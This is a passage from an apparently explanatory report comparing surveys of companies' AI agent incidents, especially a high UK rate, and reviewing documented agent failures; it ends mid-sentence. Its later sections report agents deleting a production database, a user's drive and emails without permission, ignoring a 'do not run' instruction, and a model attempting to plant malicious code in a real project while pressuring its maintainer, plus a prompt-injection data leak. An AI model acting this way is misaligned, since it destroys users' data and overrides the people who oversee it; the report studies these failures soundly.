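If UK companies were no different from those elsewhere, a gap this large would appear in fewer than 1 in 20,000 random samples. Checking all eight countries for an outlier raises the chance of finding such a gap by luck to about 1 in 2,500, and checking 30 questions in each country raises it to only about 1 in 80. Given the margin of error on the UK figure, the gap could be anywhere from about 13 to 37 points.

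The true gap may well be in the lower part of that range, because national publicity tends to feature the questions on which a country stands out, and the size of a result chosen for being extreme is usually partly due to chance. When Dataiku publicised its earlier survey in the United Arab Emirates, the announcement opened with the 98% of CIOs there who said AI would shape their reputation or career, the highest share in the world according to MEA Tech Watch's *AI Accountability Gets Personal for UAE CIOs* (2026).

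The calculation also doesn't account for differences in recruitment. If the Harris Poll found its UK respondents through a different panel, that might explain the gap. Eligibility may have varied too. The earlier survey required annual revenue of $500 million "or regional equivalents". If that meant £500 million in the UK, British companies needed roughly a third more revenue than American ones to qualify.

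The UK may not be the only country with a high rate. The News International gives no rate for any other individual country, and there could be large differences behind the 28% average. If the Harris Poll kept each country's share of respondents the same as in the earlier survey, the US could also have had a rate of 53%, provided that the remaining six countries averaged about 20%.

### The UK in Dataiku's earlier survey

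The Harris Poll interviewed 600 CIOs for Dataiku between 11 December 2025 and 7 January 2026, including 75 in the UK. The published results don't include policy violations, but they show whether UK companies already differed in ways that could lead to more violations. The UK figures below come from Salivio, and most of the worldwide figures come from Dataiku's announcement.

| What the CIOs reported | UK | All countries |
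|---|---|---|
| Agents already play a part in critical work | 92% | 87% |
| They can monitor all their agents in real time | 23% | 25% |
| Employees create agents and apps faster than IT can govern them | 84% | 82% |
| AI tools built by staff could expose sensitive company data | 83% | 81% |
| Poor traceability or explainability has delayed or stopped AI projects | 84% | 85% |
| They expect new audit or explainability requirements within 12 months | 79% | 70% |
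| Board pressure to show a return on AI has grown since 2024 | 85% | 74% |

The survey had only 75 UK respondents, so chance could easily produce any of the differences in the top five rows. The nine-point difference on audit requirements is borderline, at about two standard errors, and the eleven-point difference on board pressure is probably real. UK CIOs therefore stood out for the scrutiny they faced or expected, but their reports about the agents themselves were similar to those of CIOs elsewhere.

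### More agents in important work

A company with more agents will have more violations even if each agent is as reliable as those elsewhere. The earlier survey slightly supports this explanation, since 92% of UK CIOs had agents in critical work, compared with about 86% of the others once the UK is excluded from the average. But that difference would explain little. If only companies with agents in critical work had violations, and such companies were equally prone to them everywhere, the difference would raise the UK rate only from 28% to 30%.

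But companies with five such agents and companies with five hundred would both have answered yes. In the earlier example, a company with 150 agents had a 53% chance of at least one violation in a year. With the same risk per agent, a company with 66 would have a 28% chance. UK companies would need about 2.3 times as many agents as similar companies elsewhere to account for the whole gap. That ratio is the same for any small risk per agent.

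UK companies may have been using more agents, though the coverage contains no count by country. More than eight months passed between the end of the earlier interviews and the September announcement, which is long enough for companies in one country to adopt more agents than those elsewhere. UK boards were also pressing harder for returns, and a CIO under that pressure might deploy agents sooner and in more places.

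### Weaker supervision

The share of UK companies with full monitoring of their agents was within two percentage points of the worldwide figure, and so was the share with staff building agents unchecked. If UK companies supervised their agents less, one would expect the first share to be lower and the second higher. This similarity is the main evidence against The News International's suggestion that British organisations have a governance problem of their own.

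Even on generous assumptions, a two-point difference in monitoring explains little of the gap. If real-time monitoring of every agent prevented all violations, and companies without it were equally at risk in every country, going from 25% of companies with full monitoring to 23% would raise the rate of violations from 28% to about 29%. The UK's 23% rests on about 17 CIOs, so the true share could be as low as 13%. That would raise the rate to 33%, still 20 points below the UK's reported rate.

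Monitoring is only one part of supervision. UK companies might be laxer about permissions, for instance by writing the refund agent's £100 limit into its instructions where a French company would have the payment system enforce it. Neither survey's published results cover this.

The September figures on audit trails and slow detection would be a better test, but the press reported them without worldwide figures for comparison. In February, Salivio gave worldwide figures next to the UK's for board pressure and audit requirements, the two questions on which the UK stood out. The UK figures on monitoring, staff building agents and delayed projects appeared alone, and on all of these the UK turned out to be close to average. If the September figures were selected the same way, UK CIOs were probably about as able as others to produce an audit trail, and about as slow to detect a rogue agent. This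 is a guess from one precedent, and a reporter may simply have left out the worldwide figures.

Other research finds weak governance beyond the UK. A week before Dataiku's announcement, Ducellier (2026) reported in *IA en entreprise* that French companies were struggling to govern AI, and that "ghost agents" were multiplying outside the control of IT departments there, as everywhere in Europe. IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) describes governance falling behind adoption across Europe and the Middle East. In another IBM survey (2026), two-thirds of CIOs and chief technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. And if 81% of CIOs across all eight countries have lost oversight of their agents, as Dataiku announced in September, UK CIOs can't be much worse off than the rest.

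### Noticing and admitting more

Perhaps violations are just as common elsewhere and UK CIOs report more of them. To explain the whole gap, UK CIOs would have to be nearly twice as likely as CIOs elsewhere to report a violation that had happened. For example, if 59% of large companies in every country have had a violation, 90% of the UK CIOs at those companies would need to report it, compared with 48% of the CIOs elsewhere.

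The figures on scrutiny fit this explanation fairly well. A CIO who expects an audit has a reason to keep a register of incidents, and one who regularly answers to the board about AI is more likely to ask what has gone wrong. The retailer's CIO might never see a wrongly refused refund in the monitoring system, but would hear of it if the complaints team had to record which complaints involved an agent. However, board pressure could also make a CIO keep quiet about problems, and only 49% of UK CIOs said in September that they could produce an audit trail, which suggests that many did not keep thorough records.

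People who know about a problem may not admit it, and people in different countries answer surveys differently. In a 2006 study of 26 countries, Anne-Wil Harzing found large national differences in how readily people agreed with statements and how often they chose the extremes of a scale. People also gave more middling answers when the questionnaire was in English than when it was in their own language. In a 1995 study of secondary school students, Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson found that those in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint of a scale more often than those in the US and Canada. But those differences were small, and the survey of CIOs asked about an event, so it may not have offered a midpoint.

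The earlier survey provides a rough check on whether UK CIOs simply agree more readily with any statement about trouble. If they did, they should have been well above average on staff building ungoverned agents, exposed data and delayed projects, but they weren't. A general British readiness to complain therefore probably doesn't explain the gap. CIOs elsewhere may still have been more reluctant to report harm caused by their agents, since it is easier to say that staff build agents too quickly than to say that one of your agents harmed customers.

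### Different questions or different companies

The Harris Poll presumably translated the questionnaire for at least some countries, and "broke company policy" is hard to translate exactly. A German version might use *Richtlinie*, which usually suggests a formal written rule, whereas an English-speaking CIO might also count an agent that ignored an unwritten practice. If translation caused the gap, the rate should also be high in the US, and probably in Singapore, where CIOs would likely answer in English. The coverage doesn't give either country's rate.

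Asking about a different event can change the result by this much. In the August 2025 survey of data leaders in the same eight countries, Dataiku (2025) found that 59% had seen AI hallucinations or inaccuracies cause business issues. That is 28 points above September's 31%, a slightly bigger difference than the one between the UK and elsewhere. Wording alone doesn't account for the 28 points, because the two surveys questioned different kinds of executive and inaccuracies can come from any AI system. But a CIO who took "broke company policy" to include any harmful mistake would be answering nearly the same question as in 2025.

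Differences in industry could also explain some of the gap. An agent at a bank, retailer or phone company can affect customers in more ways than one at a maker of machine parts, and services make up a larger share of the economy in the UK than in Germany, Japan or South Korea. The coverage doesn't break the respondents down by industry. But the mix of industries would have to differ greatly between the UK and elsewhere to explain the whole gap. For example, if 60% of consumer-facing companies and 20% of other companies reported a violation, consumer-facing companies would need to make up over 80% of the UK sample and only about 20% of the sample elsewhere.

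Several of these causes together could explain the gap even if each were much smaller. Suppose UK companies have 1.4 times as many agents as companies elsewhere, and UK CIOs report 90% of violations while CIOs elsewhere report 60%. Even if agents were equally reliable everywhere, those two differences would produce reported rates of 53% in the UK and 28% elsewhere. About 59% of large UK companies would actually have had a violation, against 47% elsewhere, so the real gap would be about half the reported one.

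## What have other surveys of firms found, and why do their figures differ so much?

Other surveys from November 2025 to November 2026 put the share of organisations that have had trouble with AI agents at between 29% and 98%. Much of the spread comes from what each survey counted. When the question is about agents overstepping their limits, or about "incidents", roughly half or more of respondents say yes. When the question is limited to specific or serious harm, the share usually falls to between 29% and 42%. None of these surveys tests whether the UK really has more trouble than other countries.

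### The surveys

A month after Dataiku's announcement, the software company ServiceNow published a much higher UK figure of 88%, from a poll of cybersecurity leaders covering the past year (Kelly, 2026, *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"*). Gravitee, whose software manages agents, has published three different figures within a year. SecurityBrief UK's *UK firms to deploy AI agents despite risks & job losses ahead* (2025) reported that 82% of UK chief technology officers said agents had acted outside expected parameters at least once. IT Brief UK's *Half of corporate AI agents running without oversight* (2026) gave a figure of 88% for security or privacy incidents in the UK and US. Nine months later, DIGIT's *Half of firms report AI agent security incidents* (2026) gave 52%.

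The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, ran two of the surveys, and in each case a vendor paid for the work and helped write the questions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), based on the survey for Zenity, found that 53% of organisations had had agents exceed their intended permissions. The survey for Token Security found that 65% had had an agent-related incident (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm working for Cequence Security, also found 65%, but this was the share of enterprises that had seen agents act out of scope (Mascellino, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 2026).

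Two of the surveys sampled only organisations with agents in live use. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) reports the highest figure, 98%, from one of them. Kore.ai's *New Kore.ai Survey* (2026) reports that 79% of organisations in the other had needed to reverse an agent's action.

BSI, the UK's national standards body, and IBM asked about all kinds of AI. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) reports that 75% of firms had an AI failure. IBM's survey found that an AI-related incident had reached the board or senior leadership at four in five large organisations (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*).

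Dates in the table are those of the interviews where the sponsor gave them, and otherwise of publication.

| Sponsor and what it sells | Who answered | Date | Event counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee (agent management) | UK chief technology officers | Nov 2025 | Agent acted outside expected parameters | Any time | 82% |
| Zenity (agent security) | 445 IT and security professionals, various countries | Sep and Nov 2025 | Agent exceeded its intended permissions | Not stated | 53% |
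| Zenity | The same people | Sep and Nov 2025 | Security incident involving an agent | Past year | 47% |
| Cequence (application and agent security) | 202 IT and security decision-makers, mostly at North American firms | Aug 2026 | Agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access | Not stated | 65% |
| Cequence | The same people | Aug 2026 | The same, with measurable impact | Not stated | 29% |
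| ServiceNow (IT management and agent controls) | UK cybersecurity leaders | Oct 2026 | Agent-related security incident | Past year | 88% |
| Gravitee | 750 technology leaders, US and UK | Feb 2026 | Security or privacy incident, experienced or suspected | Past year | 88% |
| Gravitee | 900 technology leaders, US and UK | Nov 2026 | Security or privacy incident, experienced | Past year | 52% |
| Token Security (agent identity and access) | 418 IT and security professionals | Jan 2026 | Agent-related incident | Past year | 65% |
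| Rubrik (data recovery and agent controls) | 804 senior executives, nine countries including the UK | Dec 2025 to Jan 2026 | Disruptive agent-related incident | Any time | 98% |
| Kore.ai (agent-building platform) | 408 US IT and engineering leaders | May 2026 | Had to reverse an agent's action | Not stated | 79% |
| Kore.ai | The same people | May 2026 | Lost revenue through an agent failure | Not stated | 42% |
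| BSI (standards, certification and training) | 1,287 business leaders, nine markets | Oct 2026 | Any AI failure | Past year | 75% |
| IBM (AI and governance software) | 3,221 executives in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Sep 2026 | AI-related incident that reached the board or senior leadership | Past year | 80% |
| Dataiku (AI and agent management) | 685 CIOs, eight countries | Sep 2026 | Agent broke policy and affected the business or customers | Not stated | 31% (UK 53%) |

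### From 65% to 29%

The EMA survey shows the effect of a definition most clearly, because the same 202 people's answers give 29% if only harmful incidents count and 65% if near misses count too. About 59 people reported an out-of-scope action with a measurable impact on the organisation, and about 72 reported a near miss that someone caught in time. Another 69 or so knew of no such action, and two were unsure.

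If the invented retailer's payment system rejected the refund, the forged receipt for £900 would be a near miss and would count towards the 65% but not the 29%. If the system paid the refund, the incident would count towards both.

The 29% still combines different kinds of measurable impact. According to TechInformed, the answer option's examples were data exposure and financial, operational or reputational consequences. EMA's report doesn't break the impacts down by type or severity.

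Other surveys also found lower figures for more serious harm. Springer Professional described a study of AI in general in which 95% of executives had experienced some negative consequence, almost three-quarters called the damage significant, and 39% reported a severe or extremely severe incident. Business Today's *AI Governance Gap* (2026) covered another study, in which about 30% of organisations had suffered a "major" AI-related security incident in the past year.

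### Is the match with Dataiku's 31% a coincidence?

EMA's 29% and Dataiku's worldwide 31% both include only cases where an agent had an effect. Their similarity adds little evidence that about three in ten large companies have had a harmful agent, though that may be roughly right.

EMA's survey had 202 respondents, so the 95% interval around its 29% runs from 23% to 35%. Even perfect random samples of the same companies, with the same sample sizes as these two surveys, would give results within two points of each other only about 40% of the time, so the closeness of the two figures is partly luck, whatever the true rates are.

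The two surveys also counted different events. The £80 refund on the late toaster would count for Dataiku on a literal reading, but EMA's respondents might not have called it out of scope, because the refund agent was doing its normal job within its permissions. An agent that read customer files it had no reason to read, at a company with no written rule about them, might count for EMA but not for Dataiku.

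The surveys also covered different kinds of companies. In EMA's sample, 71% of respondents worked for organisations based in North America, and about half worked for organisations with 1,000 to 2,499 employees, many of which would be too small to meet a $500 million revenue threshold. Dataiku's 31% is an average over eight countries, at least one of which had a rate of 53%. If Dataiku's US rate were well above that average, the apparent agreement with EMA's mostly North American sample would disappear.

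EMA also included organisations that were only evaluating agents, according to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*. Of those surveyed, 46% were scaling agents across departments and another 31% were moving prototypes into production. If all the measurable harm occurred in those two groups, the rate of harm among them was 38%. If Dataiku left out companies without agents, its rate might also rise, but probably by less, since 87% of the CIOs in its earlier survey already had agents in critical work.

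Identical percentages are common in the table, even for different events. EMA and Token Security both report 65%, ServiceNow and Gravitee both report 88%, and Zenity's 53% for exceeded permissions matches Dataiku's UK figure for policy violations that had an effect. The table has 16 percentages, and 16 whole numbers picked at random from 29 to 98 would include one or two ties on average.

### What counts as an incident

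Gravitee's last two surveys used the same twelve-month period and similar respondents, but the share reporting an incident fell from 88% to 52%. Firms were adding agents quickly during 2026. The share running more than 150 rose from 7% to 16% between April and November, so one would expect more incidents. A likely explanation for the fall is that the 88% included incidents that respondents only suspected. If nothing else had changed, about two in five of the earlier yes answers would have been based only on suspicion. But the sample also changed, from 750 people to 900, which may explain part of the fall.

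The November survey's own figures are not quite consistent either. DIGIT reported that 58% of respondents had needed to revoke an agent's access during a live security incident, which is more than the 52% who had experienced an agent-related incident in the past year. Perhaps the 58% includes older incidents, or ones with some other cause.

In Token Security's survey, every respondent with an incident reported a material effect on the business, so the rate for harm is also 65%, more than twice EMA's. One explanation is that people rarely call something an incident unless it has done damage, so respondents left out near misses. Or the questionnaire may not have offered "no impact" as an answer. The most common effect was data exposure, at 61%, while 35% reported a financial cost. If those are shares of the organisations that had an incident, about 23% of all respondents lost money.

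Zenity published two very different figures from one survey. Its official result was that agents had exceeded their permissions at 53% of organisations, but its chief executive, Ben Kliger, said that violations were "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". Kliger seems to have counted everyone except the 8% of respondents who said that their agents never exceeded their permissions. The other 39% may have said that it happened rarely or that they didn't know.

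Kore.ai has described its 79% figure in two ways. The press release gives it as the share of enterprises that have had to reverse an agent's action. Kore.ai's *Agent Productivity Index 2026* (2026) gives it as the share of consequential actions that people had to reverse, which would mean that agents get most important decisions wrong. The press release's version could be true even if agents almost always get them right. If each company's agents took 1,000 consequential actions and one in 640 needed reversing, 79% of companies would have reversed at least one. The notes to the *Index* describe its percentages as shares of respondents, so the press release is probably correct.

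A reversal also doesn't always mean that an agent broke a rule. The retailer might cancel a correct refund because the customer decided to keep the kettle. Firms with better controls may intervene more often, too. Customer Experience Dive reported on a survey by Sinch, which sells customer messaging services. Three-quarters of the large enterprises surveyed had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent, including 81% of those with mature governance.

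IBM's results cover nearly as wide a range as the whole table. Four in five executives in its September survey reported an incident that had reached senior leaders. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) reports that in IBM's annual study of data breaches, 21% of organisations had a breach involving an AI model or application. An incident might well reach senior leaders without being a breach, for example if a chatbot embarrasses the company on social media.

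### Periods, jobs and firms without agents

A longer period gives incidents more time to happen. Kroll, a risk consultancy, found that 76% of businesses had had a security incident involving AI in the past two years. If the risk was the same in both years, and an incident in one year didn't change the chance of one in the next, the share for a single year would be 1 − √0.24, or 51%. If the same businesses had incidents in both years, it would be 76%. The true figure is probably between the two. For agents, the period matters less now than it will later, because many companies started using them so recently that "ever" and "in the past year" cover much the same events.

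The respondent's job may matter more. ServiceNow's 88% and Dataiku's 53% both describe UK organisations in the autumn of 2026, but ServiceNow asked cybersecurity leaders, whose teams log attacks whether or not they succeed. The retailer's head of security could record the forged receipt as an incident even if the payment system stopped the refund, while its CIO could truthfully tell Dataiku that nothing had affected the business. But a security team would have no reason to log an agent that misread the returns policy. The two percentages therefore cover overlapping sets of events, each including some that the other leaves out.

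Restricting a survey to organisations with live agents raises the rate, but it can't fully explain Economist Enterprise's 98%. The companies it surveyed had annual revenue of at least $500 million and were probably much like Dataiku's. If all of Dataiku's reported violations occurred at the 87% of companies with agents in critical work, the rate among those companies would be 36%, still 62 points lower. The remaining difference probably comes from the word "disruptive", since an agent that stops working for an afternoon is disruptive even if it breaks no policy. Only about 16 of Economist Enterprise's 804 executives answered no, so the question barely distinguishes well-run companies from badly run ones.

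Some published descriptions of samples are unreliable. Kore.ai's press release claims a margin of error of 3 points, but a random sample of 408 has a maximum margin of nearly 5 points, and a margin of 3 would take more than 1,000 people. It also describes the respondents as representative of the US population by age, although all were between 34 and 50. The *Index* says they came from four states and from companies with 1,001 to 5,000 employees, while the press release says the companies had 2,000 or more.

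### Surveys by bodies with nothing to sell

No official body or university appears to have published a rate of agent incidents among firms. The UK government's latest large survey of AI in business is the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). It groups its key findings under adoption, impact, barriers, future plans, and trust and safety, with no heading for incidents. The ONS figures measure how many businesses use AI. The government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey does count incidents. In 2025 it found that 43% of UK businesses had identified a breach or attack in the past year, but most of those were phishing attempts unrelated to agents.

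BSI and ISACA are closer to being independent, though not fully. BSI doesn't sell software for controlling agents, but it earns money from certifying and training organisations in AI management. Its 75% figure also includes failures of any AI system. ISACA, a professional association for IT security and audit professionals, surveyed 681 of them across Europe. The findings in Compare the Cloud's *Most European Organisations Cannot Say How Quickly They Could Shut Down* cover how well organisations could halt or explain a failing AI system, not how many had needed to.

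### What agreement between the surveys can show

Commissioned surveys can all be wrong in the same direction. Their sponsors sell similar products, many of the surveys probably recruit from similar online panels, and a vendor that found hardly any problems would have little reason to publish. Averaging more such surveys reduces random error but not shared bias. If ten surveys each had a margin of error of 7 points and each overstated the true rate by 15 points, their average would have a margin of error of only about 2 points but would still be 15 points too high.

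The surveys do make it hard to believe that harmful agent failures are rare among large companies that use agents. EMA's 29% is the lowest result in the table. If the true share were 10%, more than one in five of the unaffected organisations would have to have reported measurable harm by mistake. One careless survey could produce that many false reports, but it is less likely that several would, since they asked different professions different questions and most would need an even higher rate of false answers.

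Comparisons within a single survey deserve more trust than the percentages themselves. Any flaw in EMA's sample affected both of its figures, so the finding that more than half of the organisations with an out-of-scope action reported only a near miss is more reliable than either the 65% or the 29%. That finding still depends on respondents knowing about any harm, and a data leak can take months to be discovered.

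The other surveys neither confirm nor contradict Dataiku's finding that the UK has more trouble than elsewhere. Kelly gives only the UK result from ServiceNow's survey, and SecurityBrief UK gives only the UK figure, 82%, from Gravitee's 2025 survey. The published results from BSI, Economist Enterprise and Gravitee's two 2026 surveys combine the UK with other places. Gravitee's November survey offers some evidence on one proposed cause, the mix of industries. Incidents were most common in financial services, at 66% against 52% overall. Even if every UK company in Dataiku's survey had been a bank, and the companies elsewhere a typical mix, a 14-point difference like that would account for just over half of the 25-point gap.

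## What have AI agents done wrong in documented cases, and why?

Most of the well-documented failures of 2025 and 2026 were accidents in which an agent, with no attacker involved, deleted something or told a customer something false. The agent usually had more access than its task required. The coverage of Dataiku's survey doesn't describe any incidents, so these cases are the best available guide to what the CIOs may have had in mind. They are an imperfect guide because only one happened at a company clearly large enough for the survey, and no incident at a UK firm is well documented.

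### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It lost its database on 24 April 2026, according to the *Railway API* page of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The next day, the company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers test changes away from live data. It found login details that didn't match and, without being asked to delete anything, tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

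To do this, the agent needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent Railway one request, and nine seconds later the live database was gone. The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The most recent copy stored elsewhere was three months old.

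On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, whereas 68% of the UK CIOs expected to need more than 24 hours to detect a rogue agent, though a missing database is much easier to notice than a run of bad refunds.

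Railway eventually recovered the data, as Crane announced in a message of 27 April reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site and the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. So the early reports that the agent had destroyed every backup were wrong, although PocketOS had to work from the three-month-old copy over the weekend.

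Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating one didn't make that option obvious. Both accept that this token allowed far more than its purpose required. Railway's dashboard also gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a deletion requested directly by a program took effect at once.

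Crane later asked the agent why it had done this. In what Crane calls a confession, the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model composes such an explanation afterwards from the text available to it, and an angry question makes an apology more likely. A rule quoted in the answer is more useful. It prohibited destructive "git commands" unless the user requested them. The agent didn't use Git, a program for tracking versions of code, to delete the volume, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover the deletion.

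Computing's article on PocketOS, *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, used the word "rogue", as did the headlines about Dataiku's survey. If PocketOS had been large enough to take part in the survey, its CIO could have reported a rogue agent without hesitation.

### A photographer's drive and a researcher's inbox

The AI Incident Database's *Tassos M* page dates another deletion to 27 November 2025. The user was a photographer and graphic designer in Greece. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from the UK's professional body for chartered accountants, says the agent was sorting the user's files when it deleted them. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), which is based on an interview with the user, says Tassos M was instead using Antigravity, Google's programming agent, to build a program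 that would sort photographs by rating.

At one point the program's server needed a restart. According to Futurism, the agent said it first had to delete the cache, a store of temporary files. It then ran a Windows command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The agent ran the command on the whole D: drive instead of the project's folder.

Tassos M had switched on "Turbo mode", in which the agent runs commands without waiting for approval, so no one had a chance to spot the error. The command also bypassed the Recycle Bin. Tassos M never recovered the deleted files but had copies of most of them on another drive. Tassos M accepted part of the blame, and Google said it was investigating.

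People have wiped drives with the same kind of mistyped command for decades. A less familiar failure occurred in February 2026. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, gave OpenClaw, an agent that can run on a user's own computer, access to an email inbox and told it to confirm before acting. OpenClaw began deleting emails without confirmation, and Yue had to switch off the computer to stop it.

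Yue had tested the agent on a dummy inbox first. ICAEW reports Yue as saying that the real inbox was so large that the agent lost the original instruction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software commonly replaces older text with a summary when space runs out. If the summary omits an instruction, the model no longer has it. A small dummy inbox would not have filled the space, so the test could not have revealed the problem. The invented retailer could have the same problem if its refund agent's £100 limit were a sentence at the start of a very long case.

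### Amazon's disputed outage

The case closest to Dataiku's sample happened at Amazon, which denies that AI was to blame. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an engineer at Amazon's cloud computing division had let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, try to resolve a problem by itself in December 2025. According to ICAEW's summary, the agent worked without the proper permissions and caused a 13-hour disruption to a tool for examining cloud costs.

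Amazon replied the next day that the cause was a misconfigured role, meaning that someone had set up a set of permissions wrongly. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. The two accounts are compatible, because the agent did something harmful that the wrong permissions allowed.

A CIO who saw an incident the way Amazon did in its reply could truthfully answer the survey by saying that no agent had broken company policy, since the agent did only what its account allowed. Another CIO could report the same incident as a violation.

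### Cases that reached customers

Who Gives A Crap, an Australian company that sells toilet paper by subscription, raised its prices in 2026. According to CX Foundation (2026), one customer received an email saying that the price would rise from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The "24" was a typing error for 48. The correct increase was about 5%, but the email implied that each roll would cost more than twice as much.

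When the customer wrote to ask about this, the company's AI customer service agent confirmed the wrong figure and apologised for the unclear message, according to CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*. The company shut the agent down after someone pointed out the mistake. It said it had found and corrected the cause, which the coverage doesn't specify. A human clerk might also have trusted the email, but would probably have been more suspicious of a price that had doubled.

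OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, describes another case, in which a car dealer's chatbot offered a customer the wrong price for a vehicle. The dealer honoured the offer, so the harm fell mainly on the business. A CIO at such a business might have counted this as a violation, even though the chatbot only exchanged messages with a customer.

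The UK has far fewer documented cases. Fortune (2025) reported that a Virgin Money chatbot had scolded a customer after mistaking the bank's own name for an insult. The bank's newer chatbot didn't repeat the error. The incident involved no action in another system, so it was not an agent failure in the sense used here.

The closest thing to a UK case involving an AI agent is a report of unauthorised discounts at an online retailer. King of Computer Media's *UK E-commerce Giant Faces Legal Battle* (2026) describes the retailer as a giant in its headline but as a small business in its opening lines, so the report is a poor basis for any conclusion.

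### Causes that are ordinary management failures

Excessive permissions are the most obvious cause in these cases. They explain why the PocketOS agent's attempt to delete things succeeded, though not why it made the attempt. The request would have failed if the token had worked only for web domains. A careless contractor with the same token could have done the same damage. The firm and its suppliers are responsible for setting permissions, however good or bad the model is.

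Missing rules are partly a management failure, because the firm writes the instructions. But a firm can't list everything an agent mustn't do, any more than it could for an employee. The rule about git commands left a gap because it banned irreversible changes to code but didn't mention the customer database. A person would normally understand that the ban applied to both. Firms that rely on a model to fill such gaps are trusting its judgement, often without having decided to.

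An agent may also act on a false belief about the system it is working in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The equivalent at the invented retailer would be telling the refund agent that it was in test mode while its payments went to real bank accounts.

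If the PocketOS agent's explanation is right, its mistaken belief was different because nobody had told it that the volume belonged only to the staging environment. It guessed when it could have checked or asked. The model made this error itself, although better permissions would have contained it.

### Faults in the model

None of the cases above involved prompt injection, which exploits a weakness of the model. In the best-known example, a demonstration in June 2025, the company Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, pass on confidential information without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, tested agents in a live laboratory over several weeks and documented some obeying people who had no authority over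 them. There is little public evidence of how often this weakness harms firms.

The clearest evidence of a model taking harmful actions that nobody requested comes from a hacking challenge that the AI Security Institute ran on a simulated network in July 2026. The institute left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse so it could measure the models' full ability.

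According to AISI's *Incident Report*, nearly all the unsanctioned actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI accepted some responsibility. In some runs a faulty prompt suggested that the challenge had no legitimate solution, and nobody was monitoring the agents. The institute also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. But agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had the right instructions.

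Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes this incident and its own earlier ones to poor operational security and two faults in its models: a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it carry on, regardless of the evidence.

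Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute then looked for the second fault by replaying the incident in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They included up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more they included, the more often Mythos 5 answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet with all 16, it still went on with the attack in every sample. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

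A false belief can't be the whole explanation, because the model could state the truth when questioned. This is worrying for firms because an agent's answers about what it is allowed to do may not predict what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but smaller gaps in several other models. However, the original test was not much like a refund desk, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

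Outside a laboratory, it is harder to tell whether the model or the software around it caused a failure. In a December 2025 case recounted by Crane, a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee blamed a bug in the feature that was supposed to restrict the agent, although the behaviour looks like a fault in the model.

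### When each agent leaves the check to another

Several agents working together can cause a failure that none of them would cause alone. Suppose the retailer has one agent to read receipts, another to approve refunds and a third to pay them. Each can do its part correctly while none checks that the receipt is genuine. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem by comparing single agents with teams given the same work.

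In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They worked from 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500.

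It could not do both. Catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, and even a program that treated nobody else would cost

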